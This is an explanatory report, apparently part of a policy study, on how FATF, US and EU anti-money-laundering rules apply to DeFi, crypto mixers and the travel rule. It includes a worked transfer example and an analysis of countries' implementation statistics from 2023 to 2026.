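These numbers are less worrying than they look, because many of the 132 may have correctly found nothing. North America and Europe account for about 60% of DeFi activity, and the FATF itself tells small countries with little exposure to devote few resources to the problem.

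Larger jurisdictions have less excuse. Twelve protocols account for over 60% of the money in DeFi, and twenty for more than 70%. Supervisors could cover most of the money with about twenty investigations like the one of Larkspur above, without investigating the thousands of other protocols, most of which are tiny or dead. Voting records and key permissions are public.

Bermuda provides an example of success so far. It has licensed DerivaDex Bermuda under a sandbox, a scheme for testing new products under close supervision, with a limit of 1,000 active users. The firm applied for the licence itself and the regulator knew how it was governed, so nobody had to identify a controller who was reluctant to come forward. The test for who counts as a provider has hardly been tried on the arrangements it was written for.

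### Developers who never hold the money

The United States has had the sharpest dispute over developers. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau whose 2013 guidance first brought exchangers under US law, published longer guidance on particular crypto business models in May 2019. For wallets, Morgan Lewis lists four factors: who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over the value.

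A company that holds customers' keys is a money transmitter and has to register. Someone using an unhosted wallet on their own behalf generally is not, according to a summary of the guidance on JD Supra, a legal publisher. If a wallet needs several keys, the provider's status depends on the details. For example, if a wallet needs two of three keys, and the customer holds two and a company holds one, the company can confirm a payment but cannot make one alone. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for crypto users and developers, quotes FinCEN's conclusion that such a provider "does not accept and transmit value", provided it limits itself to that role.

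FinCEN applied similar logic to mixers, which pool many people's coins and pay out different ones so that outsiders cannot match senders with recipients. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists anonymising services among the businesses that generally have to register, and providers of anonymising software among those that often do not. A firm that takes in the coins is transmitting money, whereas someone who publishes a program that lets users mix coins themselves is supplying a tool.

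FinCEN and the FATF both use the word "control", but FinCEN means control over the customer's money and the FATF means control over the arrangement. A founder who can win a vote on fees but cannot move anyone's tokens is only a software supplier under FinCEN's test and may still be a VASP under the FATF's. Larkspur might be covered by both tests if whoever can rewrite the contracts can also redirect the tokens in the pool.

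Samourai Wallet shows how little protection FinCEN's 2019 guidance gave. Its users kept their own keys, and a contributor to Bitcoin Magazine read the guidance as leaving alone unhosted wallets like this one. But Samourai also earned fees from a mixing service, which it ran with the help of a server in Iceland. US prosecutors charged the founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, who pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to transmit money that they knew came from crime. In November 2025 a court sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. According to the FATF, the service handled over $237 million in illegal transactions, and the founders promoted it to criminals, telling a darknet forum that it made virtual assets "untraceable, clean".

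Tornado Cash is closer to pure software. Users of this Ethereum mixer deposit a fixed sum in a smart contract and later withdraw it to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that shows they made one of the deposits but not which one. From 2020 nobody could alter the main contracts or stop a withdrawal. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that contracts nobody can change are not property that the Treasury may block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

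The case against the developers continued. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. In May 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced another, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months for money laundering.

In both US cases, prosecutors relied on a branch of the unlicensed money transmission law that makes it a crime to transmit funds known to come from crime, whether or not the business had to register. The convictions therefore do not establish that wallet developers have to register and identify their customers. A developer might have no such duty and still go to prison for knowingly moving criminal funds. Most people would accept that rule for a bank clerk, but the defence objects that someone who cannot hold, stop or redirect a payment is not transmitting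 it, whatever they know. The judge in Storm's case ruled before the trial that the crime does not require control over the funds, let alone "total independent control".

Bitcoin Fog is a simpler case because the mixer took in customers' coins, which made it a service under any definition. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, in September 2026, in a decision about the venue and the forensic evidence.

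US policy has moved in the developers' favour. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges under the knowing-transmission branch if the software was truly decentralised and no third party had custody and control of users' assets.

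In September 2026 CFTC staff issued a "no-action" letter for providers of passive software, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Frees Non-Custodial Software Developers From Broker Rules* (2026). The letter sets out when staff will not recommend enforcing brokers' rules under commodities law. It does not cover money-laundering law.

On 5 October 2026 the Treasury went further and withdrew two proposed rules. One would have required banks and other financial firms to record, verify and report certain transactions with unhosted wallets, and the other would have imposed special measures on mixing. FinCEN (2026) described the withdrawal as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. The 2019 guidance remains, so a mixer that takes in customers' coins still has to register.

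None of this is statute, and a later administration could reverse it. Versions of the Clarity Act, a broad crypto bill, have included an exemption from money transmitter rules for developers who cannot control customers' funds. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported in mid-September that the bill had stalled, with a handful of Republicans also opposed. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) gives the procedural vote as 49 to 50 and reported in late October that the bill was still awaiting action. For now, US developers who never hold funds have favourable guidance and a friendly Justice Department, but there are two recent examples of courts convicting developers.

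### Does the regime depend on firms that the technology removes?

A deeper objection comes from Jiang (2026), a law professor at the University of Florida, who argues in *Crypto Money Laundering* that the main weakness of US anti-money-laundering law is its reliance on trusted intermediaries. Crypto's designers wanted people to trade without trusting a bank, with the protocol guaranteeing the transaction instead. Regulators respond by trying to put a bank-like firm back in the middle. Jiang thinks rules built this way will fit crypto badly, whatever their details.

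The FATF finds that services that present themselves as decentralised often still have intermediaries. Centralised elements "frequently persist" through concentrated token holdings, administrator keys and fees. The FATF does not say how many services this describes, and its survey can hardly provide a count when 132 governments have identified none.

The two agree on the facts more than they first appear to. Jiang also treats decentralisation as a spectrum across development, governance and operation, and suggests that Bitcoin may be the only network near the fully decentralised end. Most projects are somewhere in the middle, and some are decentralised in little more than name. Jiang would keep the existing approach for the centralised ones.

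The FATF and Jiang disagree mainly over the projects in the middle. The FATF would look for the controllers and license them. Jiang would have regulators move away from intermediaries for these projects. They would instead analyze the public ledger, using AI models to spot suspicious patterns, and rely on a tiered digital identity system. People could make small payments under a pseudonym but would need verification for larger ones.

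The identity system works only if someone makes the contracts demand the credential. If a contract has a controller, a regulator can order the controller to add this check, which is the FATF's method again. If there is no controller and nobody can change the code, nobody can add the check, and users who dislike it on other services can move to the service without it. Ledger analysis avoids this problem because it needs no cooperation from the software, but it only identifies an address, and an exchange or other business must still supply a name.

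Figures that Jiang cites from the analysis firm Chainalysis also support keeping the old approach for a while. Centralised exchanges, which plainly meet the definition, received about 60% of laundered crypto, while DeFi protocols received 13%. However, the DeFi share had been growing, and the figures leave out any crypto that the analysts failed to recognise as criminal.

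## How does the travel rule work?

When a firm sends money or crypto for a customer, the travel rule requires it to tell the firm at the other end who the payer and payee are. Banks have done this for decades, because a payment message has room for names. A blockchain transfer doesn't, so crypto exchanges had to build a separate system to send the names. That system works reasonably well when both exchanges must follow the rule and can find each other, and poorly otherwise.

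### From bank wires to crypto

US regulators issued the American version of the travel rule on 3 January 1995, for transfers of $3,000 or more. A notice in the Federal Register (2020) describes two rules. The first requires the payer's bank to record the payer's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions and the payee's bank. The second, the travel rule itself, requires that bank to include this information in the payment order it sends to the next bank, and each bank along the way to pass it on. Banks pass on the payee's name and account number only if the payer has supplied them.

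The regulators wanted to leave a trail for investigators. If the police arrest the owner of a shell company, the company's bank can show them who has been paying it, so they don't have to ask every bank that might have sent the money.

The FATF adopted a similar standard for wire transfers after the attacks of September 2001, and it is now Recommendation 16. The 2019 interpretive note extended it to VASPs, which must obtain, hold and send the information "immediately and securely" (FATF, 2026).

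The EU also built on its bank rules. Pocher explains in *Traceability of crypto-asset transfers under the new EU AML/CFT regime* that the 2023 Transfer of Funds Regulation recast a 2015 regulation that covered only wire transfers. In the US, FinCEN's 2019 guidance treated the existing travel rule as covering crypto.

### Why the rule fits a blockchain badly

A bank wire is a message between banks, so the names and the payment instruction arrive together. A blockchain transfer is an entry in a public ledger that lists addresses and an amount. Adding names to it would publish them permanently, so the two providers must exchange them separately.

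To do that, they first have to find each other. The account number on a European wire identifies the payee's bank, but a blockchain address carries no identity information, according to *SoK*, a survey of compliance technology (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The address Rui gives Marta looks the same whether an exchange in Singapore holds the key or Rui keeps it on his phone. Marta's exchange may not know whether there is a provider at the other end, much as the hotel in Lyon may not know which company ran Daniel's assistant.

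Timing is also harder with blockchain transfers. A bank can reject a wire that arrives without a name, but nobody can reject a blockchain transfer, because the tokens appear at the address and the sender cannot call them back. The receiving provider can only decline to credit its customer, so the names must arrive before the tokens to help prevent anything.

*The Travel Rule and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), a comparison of EU, Swiss and US law, raises the familiar objection that the rule assumes a custodian. But even two ordinary exchanges that both want to comply must work out how to find each other and get the timing right.

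### One transfer, step by step

Suppose Marta asks her exchange in Lisbon to send tokens to Rui, who has an account at another exchange.

1. Marta's exchange collects the data. It verified her name, address and identity number when she opened the account, so it only has to ask her for Rui's name and the receiving address.
2. It finds out who controls that address. The easiest way is to let Marta pick Rui's exchange from a list. It can also look the address up in a blockchain analysis firm's database, or ask other providers whether the address is theirs.
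3. It checks the other provider: whether the firm has a licence, whether it is under sanctions and whether it can keep Marta's data safe. An exchange can do this once for each counterpart and then review it from time to time.
4. It sends the data, encrypted, through a channel separate from the blockchain. Rui's exchange confirms that the address belongs to him and that the name matches its own records.
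5. Both exchanges compare the names with sanctions lists, and many also check whether the tokens or the address have links to known crimes.
6. If nothing is wrong, Marta's exchange signs the transfer, and Rui's exchange credits him when the tokens arrive. If the data are missing or do not match, Marta's exchange holds the transfer. If the tokens have already arrived, Rui's exchange can ask for the missing details and keep them out of his account until it has an answer.

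Exchanges need a policy for the last step, since misspelt names are common and most are honest mistakes. The European Banking Authority's guidelines set out how providers in the EU should detect missing or incomplete data. AMLP Forum, a group for compliance professionals, notes that the guidelines also apply to intermediaries between the first and last providers.

The second step is the weakest. A customer who wants to avoid the rule can claim that an exchange's address is her own wallet. Databases of exchange addresses help, but Mao and colleagues list keeping them up to date among the field's persistent problems, partly because an exchange can create new addresses at any time. Asking other providers is more reliable, but it tells them that somebody is about to pay that address.

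### A common format and competing networks

Exchanges agreed fairly early on what a message should contain. The interVASP Messaging Standard (IVMS 101) dates from 2020 and defines the fields for the payer, the payee and their two providers. It separates family names from given names and allows a name in its original alphabet as well as in Latin letters. Without such a format, one exchange's "Rui Almeida" might not match another's "ALMEIDA R".

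*2024 FATF Targeted Update Summarised with Recommendations*, by the travel-rule software vendor 21 Analytics, compares IVMS 101 to ISO 20022, the format banks use for payment messages. It says IVMS 101 could better handle rejected transfers and follow-up questions. It also warns that some tools suit payments between individuals better than payments by professional traders and brokers, who may be moving tokens for their own clients.

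IVMS 101 defines the message but not how to deliver it, and the industry has never settled on one delivery method. Coinbase and other US exchanges launched a members' network called TRUST in 2022. TRISA, an open-source project, vets providers and issues them digital certificates so they can send messages directly to each other. Private companies sell their own networks. Mao and colleagues blame the lack of a single protocol for fragmented solutions and operational complexity.

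An exchange on one network may be unable to reach an exchange on another. South Korea had this problem when its rule took effect in March 2022, because its largest exchange used one network and its main competitors used another. The two networks were not connected until about a month later. Many exchanges now join several networks or pay a vendor that links them. A single network would be simpler, but its operator could become an attractive target for hackers if it stored the data centrally.

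### 1,500 euros, sent three ways

Suppose Marta is sending Rui 1,500 euros' worth of a stablecoin.

If Rui's exchange is in Singapore, which has the rule, the transfer goes through the six steps above. The Singapore exchange learns Marta's name and other identifying details, and Marta's exchange gets confirmation that the account is Rui's. When both firms use the same network, software can do this in seconds, and Marta may notice only an extra box on the withdrawal form.

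If Rui's exchange is in a country without the rule, it has no duty to answer. If it has joined a network anyway, the transfer works as before. Otherwise, Marta's exchange will probably refuse the transfer, because EU law does not let it start one until it has met its own duty to send the data. But Marta can withdraw the tokens to her own unhosted wallet and send them to Rui's exchange from there. The tokens then arrive without either exchange having received a message about the other.

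If Rui has an unhosted wallet, Marta's exchange has no provider to inform, so it asks her for Rui's name and keeps it. Since the amount is over 1,000 euros, the exchange must also check whether Marta controls the wallet. One common check is the Satoshi test, in which the customer sends a tiny amount from the wallet to show that she has the key. Another is the Address Ownership Proof Protocol, which uses a digital signature instead.

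These checks suit people who move tokens to their own wallets. Marta is paying Rui, so the wallet isn't hers. If she says so, the exchange has to judge whether the risk justifies identifying Rui. If she claims the wallet is hers, Rui can pass the Satoshi test for her by sending the tiny amount himself. The test proves only that whoever holds the key is cooperating with Marta, not that she holds it.

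### How countries treat unhosted wallets

For transfers to or from unhosted wallets, the FATF requires the provider to collect the travel rule information and leaves most of the rest to each country's view of the risk. *The Travel Rule and Unhosted Wallets* finds three different results. The EU requires an ownership check on transfers above 1,000 euros. Switzerland requires proof of ownership, which in effect bans the transfer when the customer cannot supply it. The US applies ordinary due diligence to the exchange's own customer and requires no special reporting for unhosted wallets. That remains the case because FinCEN withdrew its proposed record-keeping rule for these transfers in October 2026.

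The Swiss rule produces the best records, since an exchange nearly always knows whose wallet it is paying. But it stops Marta from paying her brother unless he cooperates with her exchange. According to the paper, both the Swiss and EU rules are restrictive enough to discourage people from using such wallets. That is plausible, though the evidence comes from reading the laws, not from measuring what users did.

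None of these versions of the rule covers a payment from one unhosted wallet to another. In the FATF's latest survey, 58 of the 66 countries that rated such payments called them high risk, but only 31 of 133 collect data on how common they are.

### Thresholds

| Rules | Threshold | Smaller transfers between providers | Larger transfers between providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | 1,000 dollars or euros | Both names and both account numbers or addresses, which the provider need not verify unless it is suspicious | Also the payer's address, identity number, or date and place of birth |
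| EU | None | Full data | Full data |
| US | 3,000 dollars | Nothing | Payer's name and address and details of the payment, plus the payee's details if the payer gave them |
| Singapore | 1,500 Singapore dollars (about 1,000 euros) | Both names and both account numbers | Also the payer's address, identity number, or date and place of birth |

Marta's 1,500 euros would be above the FATF's and Singapore's thresholds but below the American one, so a US exchange could send the same amount without passing on any names.

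The US and the EU both have a travel rule, but the differences between them cause trouble. If a US exchange sends $2,000 to an exchange in Paris, it may lawfully send no data, but the Paris exchange must notice that the data are missing. It then has to request the information, accept the risk or refuse to credit its customer.

In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed a much lower US threshold of $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, because small wires were financing terrorism and the drug trade. The proposal would also have made the rules explicitly cover crypto. The agencies withdrew it in November 2026 after nearly 3,000 comments (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). Some commenters feared that the change would push people who send money home towards less supervised channels. Others wanted a higher threshold because prices have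 roughly doubled since 1995.

The withdrawal leaves the American travel rule for crypto dependent on FinCEN's interpretation. Other countries are still changing their rules. RegAlert's *FATF Travel Rule*, a tracker of official documents, lists a Taiwanese amendment on crypto transfers from October 2026 and a new guidance note from the Bahamas in August.

### The sunrise problem

The sunrise problem is so named because countries brought in the rule at different times, as the sun rises at different hours around the world. It also affects incoming transfers, since an exchange subject to the rule may receive tokens without names attached from an exchange that is not.

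The problem lasts longer than one might expect because the rule has to apply at both ends of a transfer. Suppose providers under the rule hold half of all accounts and customers pay each other at random. The rule then applies at both ends of only a quarter of transfers (0.5 × 0.5) and at just one end of half of them. If the share rises to 90%, the rule still applies at only one end of 18% of transfers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Real payments are not random, and transfers within one country or between a few big exchanges have probably had fewer problems. But cross-border payments, which the FATF cares about most, are the most likely to have the rule at only one end.

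Exchanges dealt with this in several ways. Some allowed transfers only to an approved list of providers, which was safe but lost them business. Some joined messaging networks before their own country required it, since exchanges in stricter countries might otherwise have stopped dealing with them. Others collected and stored the data themselves and sent the tokens anyway. The British regulator accepted this last approach in August 2023, if the firm had taken reasonable steps to find out whether the other side could receive the data.

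The British approach leaves a record in one country for investigators to request later, but the receiving exchange cannot screen the payer. Refusing transfers puts more pressure on the laggards but sends customers to competitors that ask fewer questions, so few exchanges wanted to be the first to refuse.

Notabene, another seller of travel-rule software, thinks the problem is entering a second phase, in which a country has the law but nobody checks whether firms obey it. Notabene would benefit from stricter checks, but the FATF's survey supports its view, since most countries with the rule have yet to take any supervisory action over it. Marta's exchange faces the same problem whether a counterpart ignores the law or has no law to follow.

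### The privacy objection

Marta chose an exchange in Lisbon. Because of the travel rule, an exchange in Singapore now holds personal details about her too, and she has no say in how well it protects them.

Coin Center calls every such database "another honeypot for breach or abuse". It cites over 1.1 million identity-theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2022, but that is weak evidence about the travel rule because it covers identity theft of every kind. A better example is Coinbase, which disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' names, addresses and identity documents. Those were the company's own customer files, not travel-rule messages, but they contained much the same data. Coin Center also warns about abuse by governments, citing China's use of transaction data in Xinjiang.

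A leak can do more harm in crypto than in banking. A stolen wire record shows a single payment, but anyone who learns that an unhosted wallet belongs to Rui can look up its balance and every payment made from it, and can keep watching it. If the stolen file also has his home address, thieves know where to find him.

In 2020 EFF, a US digital-rights group, objected to FinCEN's wallet rule, since withdrawn, because it would have made exchanges collect identity data about people who merely transact with their customers. The EU rule makes Marta's exchange collect such data about Rui, who never agreed to anything with the exchange.

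Providers can reduce the danger without a change in the law. They can confirm that an address belongs to a vetted counterpart before they send a name, encrypt the message so only that counterpart can read it, send no more than the law requires, and delete the data when the retention period ends. That period is typically five years, according to Mao and colleagues, so two copies of Marta's details exist for years even when the firms are careful.

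Zero-knowledge proofs could go further, because they let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Marta's exchange could prove to Rui's exchange that a licensed firm has checked her passport and that her name is not on a particular sanctions list, without disclosing who she is.

A proof might work well for screening the payer, but the rule is also meant to leave names for the police, so somebody still has to keep the name. Proofs would cut the number of copies from two to one, and an investigator in Singapore would have to ask Lisbon for the name. That seems acceptable only where the two countries cooperate quickly. Current rules don't allow it, because they require the names themselves. Mao and colleagues also find a wide gap between the privacy tools that academics have built and those that firms use.

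### How supervisors check it

The public ledger shows that a transfer took place, but not whether any names went with it. An inspector could catch an exchange that sends no messages by picking fifty withdrawals from its records and asking for the matching messages. It is much harder to tell whether the exchange identified the right counterpart, or whether a customer lied about a wallet.

In June 2025 the FATF published *Best Practices on Travel Rule Supervision*, a set of non-binding examples that countries may consider when they design their supervision. A year later the FATF suggested that the low number of enforcement actions might be partly due to the difficulties described in that paper and the newness of many of the laws.

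### The 2025 revision of Recommendation 16

Also in June 2025, the FATF revised the underlying standard for the first time since crypto came under it. The changes, announced in FATF (2025), take effect by the end of 2030 and are largely about bank and card payments:

- Cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros must carry a standard set of data: name, address and date of birth.
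- The payment chain begins with the firm that takes the customer's instruction, which settles who has to put the data in the message.
- Financial institutions must use tools against fraud and error, such as checking that the recipient's name fits the account.
- Card purchases of goods and services remain exempt from the full requirements.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that when someone withdraws cash abroad, the card number accompanies the transaction, and the cardholder's name follows within three business days if the other bank asks for it. The firm adds that the revision clarifies that the travel rule does not itself require firms to screen payments against sanctions lists in real time, and leaves such screening to national rules and industry practice.

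The announcement does not explain how the changes will apply to VASPs, and the FATF has promised guidance. If VASPs have to follow the same standard, exchanges will need to send both an address and a date of birth, where many can now choose one, so each stolen message would reveal more. The recipient check would be fairly easy to apply to transfers between two exchanges, since the receiving exchange already compares names, but an unhosted wallet has no account name to compare.

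## How far have countries put the rules into practice?

Most governments that answer the FATF's questions now have a law on crypto firms, and the number with a travel rule has more than doubled since 2023. Supervision lags well behind legislation. Most countries with a travel rule have never acted on it, and evaluators have given good ratings on crypto to only about a third of the countries they assessed. Some of the FATF's percentages rose mainly because fewer countries replied.

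### Where the numbers come from

The FATF's seventh progress review, published on 16 July 2026, uses two kinds of evidence (FATF, 2026). One is a survey, run from February to June, of the 205 countries and territories in the FATF's network. The 147 governments that replied described their own progress, and nobody checked their answers. The FATF assumes that the other 58 have made no progress.

It also counts the ratings in 149 published evaluations and follow-up reports. These ratings are more reliable than a government's own account but often older. The crypto ratings of the United States, Switzerland and Sweden in the July review all date from 2020. A team visited the United States in March 2026 for a new evaluation, which FATF (2026) has since published.

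| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries reporting a travel rule law | no figure | 35 | 65 | 85 | 91 |
| Countries in that count | no figure | 90 | 94 | 117 | 109 |
| Countries with a rating on Recommendation 15 | 53 | 98 | 130 | 138 | 149 |
| Rated "largely compliant" | 12 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 51 |
| Rated "compliant" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Bahamas is the only fully compliant country. It got its rating in 2022, and that November FTX, a large crypto exchange with its headquarters there, collapsed after misusing its customers' deposits. A fully compliant country can still miss a fraud like this, because the rating covers what its anti-money-laundering rules require of crypto firms, not whether its supervisors would catch one.

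### How many countries have a travel rule?

The FATF's figure for the travel rule is 83%, or 91 of 109 countries. This leaves out the 16 governments that had not yet decided in 2026 whether to allow or ban crypto firms, because the FATF did not ask them about the travel rule. They are the furthest behind, and including them lowers the share to about 73%. A footnote in the review gives 129 travel rule respondents instead of 109, which would make the share 71%. The FATF does not explain the difference.

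The 91 with a law make up only 44% of all 205 countries and territories. The share rises to 49% if we leave out the 21 countries that ban crypto firms completely, since they have no legal firms for the rule to apply to. Some of the 58 governments that did not reply probably have a law too, so the true share is between about half and three quarters.

The change from year to year depends just as much on which countries reply. The share with a travel rule rose by ten percentage points between 2025 and 2026, but only six more countries reported a law, and the FATF counted eight fewer countries. If it had counted 117 countries, as in 2025, the 91 with a law would have made up 78%.

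The FATF reports that 86% of respondents have assessed the money-laundering risks of crypto, up from 76% a year earlier. The share rose only because the number of respondents fell from 163 to 145. The number of countries that had assessed the risks was 124 in both years.

In *The Most Important Takeaways from the FATF's Seventh Targeted Update*, Schwartzman (2026) wrote that 93% of the countries surveyed had travel rule laws "in place", but that figure includes 11 countries that were still working on a law. The article was written for Notabene, a travel-rule vendor, and firms that sell compliance software have an interest in citing the largest figure.

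A count of countries also gives Switzerland and a small island state equal weight. The FATF publishes a table of its members and other places with a lot of crypto trading or many users. The 69 countries and territories in it account for about 97% of the global market. Of these, 55 report having a travel rule law, six ban crypto completely, and eight have no law yet, including Argentina, Russia, Thailand and Vietnam. So 87% of those that allow crypto, at least in part, report having the law.

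The 87% figure better reflects the daily experience of an exchange in Lisbon, because most of its customers' transfers go to large markets. The 44% figure matters more for evasion, because a provider that wants to avoid the rules can choose which country to operate from.

### What evaluators find

Governments rate themselves more highly than outside assessors do.

| Duty | Governments reporting it in the 2026 survey | Countries where evaluators found the duty met or mostly met, out of 149 |
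|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of crypto | 124 of 145 | 48 |
| License or register providers | 95 of 130 | 59 |
| Supervise providers | 77 of 95 had inspected one | 62 |
| Impose preventive duties, including the travel rule | 91 of 109 had a travel rule law | 43 |

The columns measure slightly different things. To satisfy the evaluators on risk, a country must also show that its risk assessment has shaped what it does, for example by inspecting the riskiest firms more often. The preventive duties include customer due diligence and suspicious transaction reports as well as the travel rule, so a country can have a good travel rule and still fail on preventive duties. Some evaluations predate the laws that governments now report.

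Still, the gap on risk assessment is too wide for definitions and timing to fully explain. A ministry can commission a report on crypto risks in a few months and truthfully say it has assessed them. The FATF finds that many countries then struggle to use the results to decide whom to inspect and what to require. Only 19 countries fully met the criterion.

A country's survey answers can differ widely from its evaluation. In the 2026 survey, Belgium reported a risk assessment, a licensing law, inspections and a travel rule, but it was rated non-compliant, the lowest rating, in its 2025 evaluation. The United Arab Emirates reported the same measures plus enforcement and is rated partially compliant, but that rating is from 2021 and may be out of date.

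Evaluators rated countries highest on international cooperation, where 87 met or mostly met the standard. Cooperation may have been the easiest duty to extend to crypto because financial intelligence units and police forces already had channels for sharing information about banks.

### From passing a law to using it

By 2026, 76 of the 95 countries that require a licence or registration had licensed or registered at least one provider, the same number as in 2025 and only seven more than in 2024. The percentage the FATF reports fell from 65% to 58%, but here too the number of countries in the calculation changed, this time rising from 117 to 130.

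A country with a law and no licensed firm has not necessarily failed, because a small country may have nobody who wants to open an exchange. It is more worrying when firms are operating without having applied for a licence, but the survey results don't show which is the case.

Of the 95 countries, 77 reported that they had carried out an inspection, up from 70 of 96 the year before. The number that had taken enforcement or other administrative action fell slightly, from 70 to 67. These answers need some caution, because only 76 countries had licensed a provider, and the FATF acknowledges that some governments reported an inspection without having any licensed firm to inspect.

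Countries have used the travel rule much less. Seven years after the FATF adopted it for crypto, 55 of the 91 countries with a travel rule law had not issued a finding or directive on it or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action. The 36 that had make up about a sixth of the FATF's network. Lawmakers who want AI agent providers to pass identity information along with an agent's actions should probably expect a similar wait between a global standard and its first penalties.

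The summary of the FATF's review differs from the figures inside it. According to the summary, "almost half" of the countries with a travel rule have taken no action on it, but the actual figure is 55 of 91, or 60%. The FATF also writes there that countries with bans have made no progress in acting against illegal providers, yet 16 of the 21 countries with complete bans had taken such action, compared with 9 of 17 in 2025. The summary also has "more jurisdictions" conducting risk assessments, but the number stayed at 124.

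The detailed figures are safer to rely on than the summary because they include counts that readers can check. Compared with the summary, they make the travel rule look worse and bans look better.

### Why more countries ban crypto

The FATF lets countries ban virtual assets and providers instead of regulating them. The share of respondents with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 23% in 2026. The number of countries with bans rose from 16 to 33 by 2025 and then stopped growing, so the increase from 20% to 23% is another effect of fewer replies.

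In the last year, complete bans rose from 17 to 21, while partial bans fell from 16 to 12. The number of countries requiring a licence fell from 96 to 95, so complete bans account for all of the year's growth in the number of countries that either license crypto firms or ban them completely.

Complete bans appeal most to governments that expect little benefit from a crypto industry. A ban takes one law, whereas licensing takes a supervisor with trained staff, a budget and a process for applications. Bans are especially common in the Middle East and North Africa. A country with a complete ban also has no licensing or travel rule duties to fulfil, and can still get a good rating. Evaluators rate China and Egypt, which both ban crypto, largely compliant.

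A partial ban usually forbids paying with crypto but allows investing in it through supervised firms. Some countries also restrict mining, custody or "privacy coins" (tokens that hide who paid whom). Indonesia, Thailand, Türkiye, Russia and Cambodia have partial bans, and all five report that they require providers to have a licence.

A complete ban is harder to enforce than licensing rules. Suppose Marta's country forbade exchanges. No licensed firm would check her passport or report unusual payments, and the supervisor would have no list of firms to inspect. Marta could still install an unhosted wallet, buy tokens from a neighbour for cash, or open an account with a foreign exchange. The police would have to find these sales without a licensed exchange's records. A partial ban avoids some of these problems, because people who want to invest can still use a firm that the state can monitor.

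The FATF's table suggests that bans often do not stop people from using crypto. Apart from FATF members, the table includes only countries that have over 0.25% of global trading or are among the 30 with the highest crypto ownership and adoption. Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia and Morocco are all in it despite having complete bans. Crypto evidently hasn't disappeared in these countries, though the user figures are rough, come from open sources and can't show how many people would use it without a ban.

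Of the 33 countries with a full or partial ban, evaluators have rated only six largely compliant, 12 partially compliant and four non-compliant. The other 11 have no rating. Only one of the 33 fully met the criterion on risk. A government that has banned something may see little reason to study it, but it needs to know where the illegal trade is to stop it.

The rise from 9 to 16 countries acting against illegal providers is encouraging, but the FATF does not say how many firms these countries found or what happened to them. A single public warning could count as action, as could a nationwide series of raids.

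### Why practice lags behind

Small countries often lack the staff and expertise to apply the rules. The FATF finds that lower-capacity countries struggle most, and the ratings support this. Of the 52 countries rated compliant or largely compliant, 23 are among the FATF's 38 members and another 15 belong to MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body for European countries mostly outside the FATF. The other 14 are from the rest of the world.

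Money does not fully explain the differences between countries. Belgium is rich, and so are Australia, Denmark and Finland, which evaluators rate only partially compliant. Wealthy countries may have the staff but no agency that regards crypto as its job. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a report from a meeting of about 170 officials, bankers and campaigners in Vilnius, says that basic oversight of crypto falls between the mandates of different agencies. It also found that resources are stretched in wealthy economies. These are the views of people who work on financial crime, many of whom would benefit from larger budgets, but that interest is less of a reason to doubt what they say about mandates.

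Countries also have difficulty finding the firms. A bank has to make itself known because it needs a licence to join the payment system, but a crypto exchange can open with only a website. Evaluators found that 62 of 149 countries met or mostly met the duty to identify people and firms that provide crypto services, and 54 did not meet it at all. Even countries with good laws and willing staff can fail to find providers, especially those abroad.

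This difficulty explains missing licences much better than it explains missing travel rule enforcement, because a supervisor knows where a licensed exchange is and can ask for its messages. The FATF's preferred explanation for the missing enforcement is timing, since supervisors may still be setting up, advising firms or working on unfinished cases.

Some countries may not have acted on their travel rule laws because the laws are new, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. In the 2024 survey, 65 countries already had such a law, and by 2026 only 36 countries had acted on one. This suggests that at least 29 countries went about two years without using their law, though the figure is rough because different countries answer each year.

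Weak incentives probably explain much of the rest. A country that enforces the rules strictly pays for inspectors and may lose exchanges to its neighbours, while many victims of the laundering live elsewhere. The main penalty the FATF can impose is its grey list, which does not follow the crypto ratings closely. The June 2026 list, published by FATF (2026), included the British Virgin Islands, which were rated largely compliant on crypto, but not Belgium or Cambodia, which were both rated non-compliant.

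Vietnam was still undecided in 2026 about whether to allow crypto firms, despite having been on the grey list and rated non-compliant on crypto in 2022. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that the FATF put Vietnam on notice in October for slow progress on reform. Crypto is only part of what Vietnam has to fix, so its government could reasonably start with something else.

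Capacity seems to matter most in small and poor countries, and incentives in rich ones, where governments could afford supervisors and have had years to appoint them. If so, training courses and guidance will help small and poor countries more than rich ones. The FATF has offered a lot of both, including a symposium in December 2025 for more than 400 people from over 80 countries and observer organisations.

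### What the FATF plans next

In its current round of evaluations, the FATF gives each country a roadmap of the most important improvements to make by a deadline, as it explained after its June meeting (FATF 2026). That should put more pressure on governments than a rating alone, though evaluators may leave crypto off the roadmap if they find more important problems. In the press release on the July review, the FATF's president said effective implementation "can no longer be delayed".

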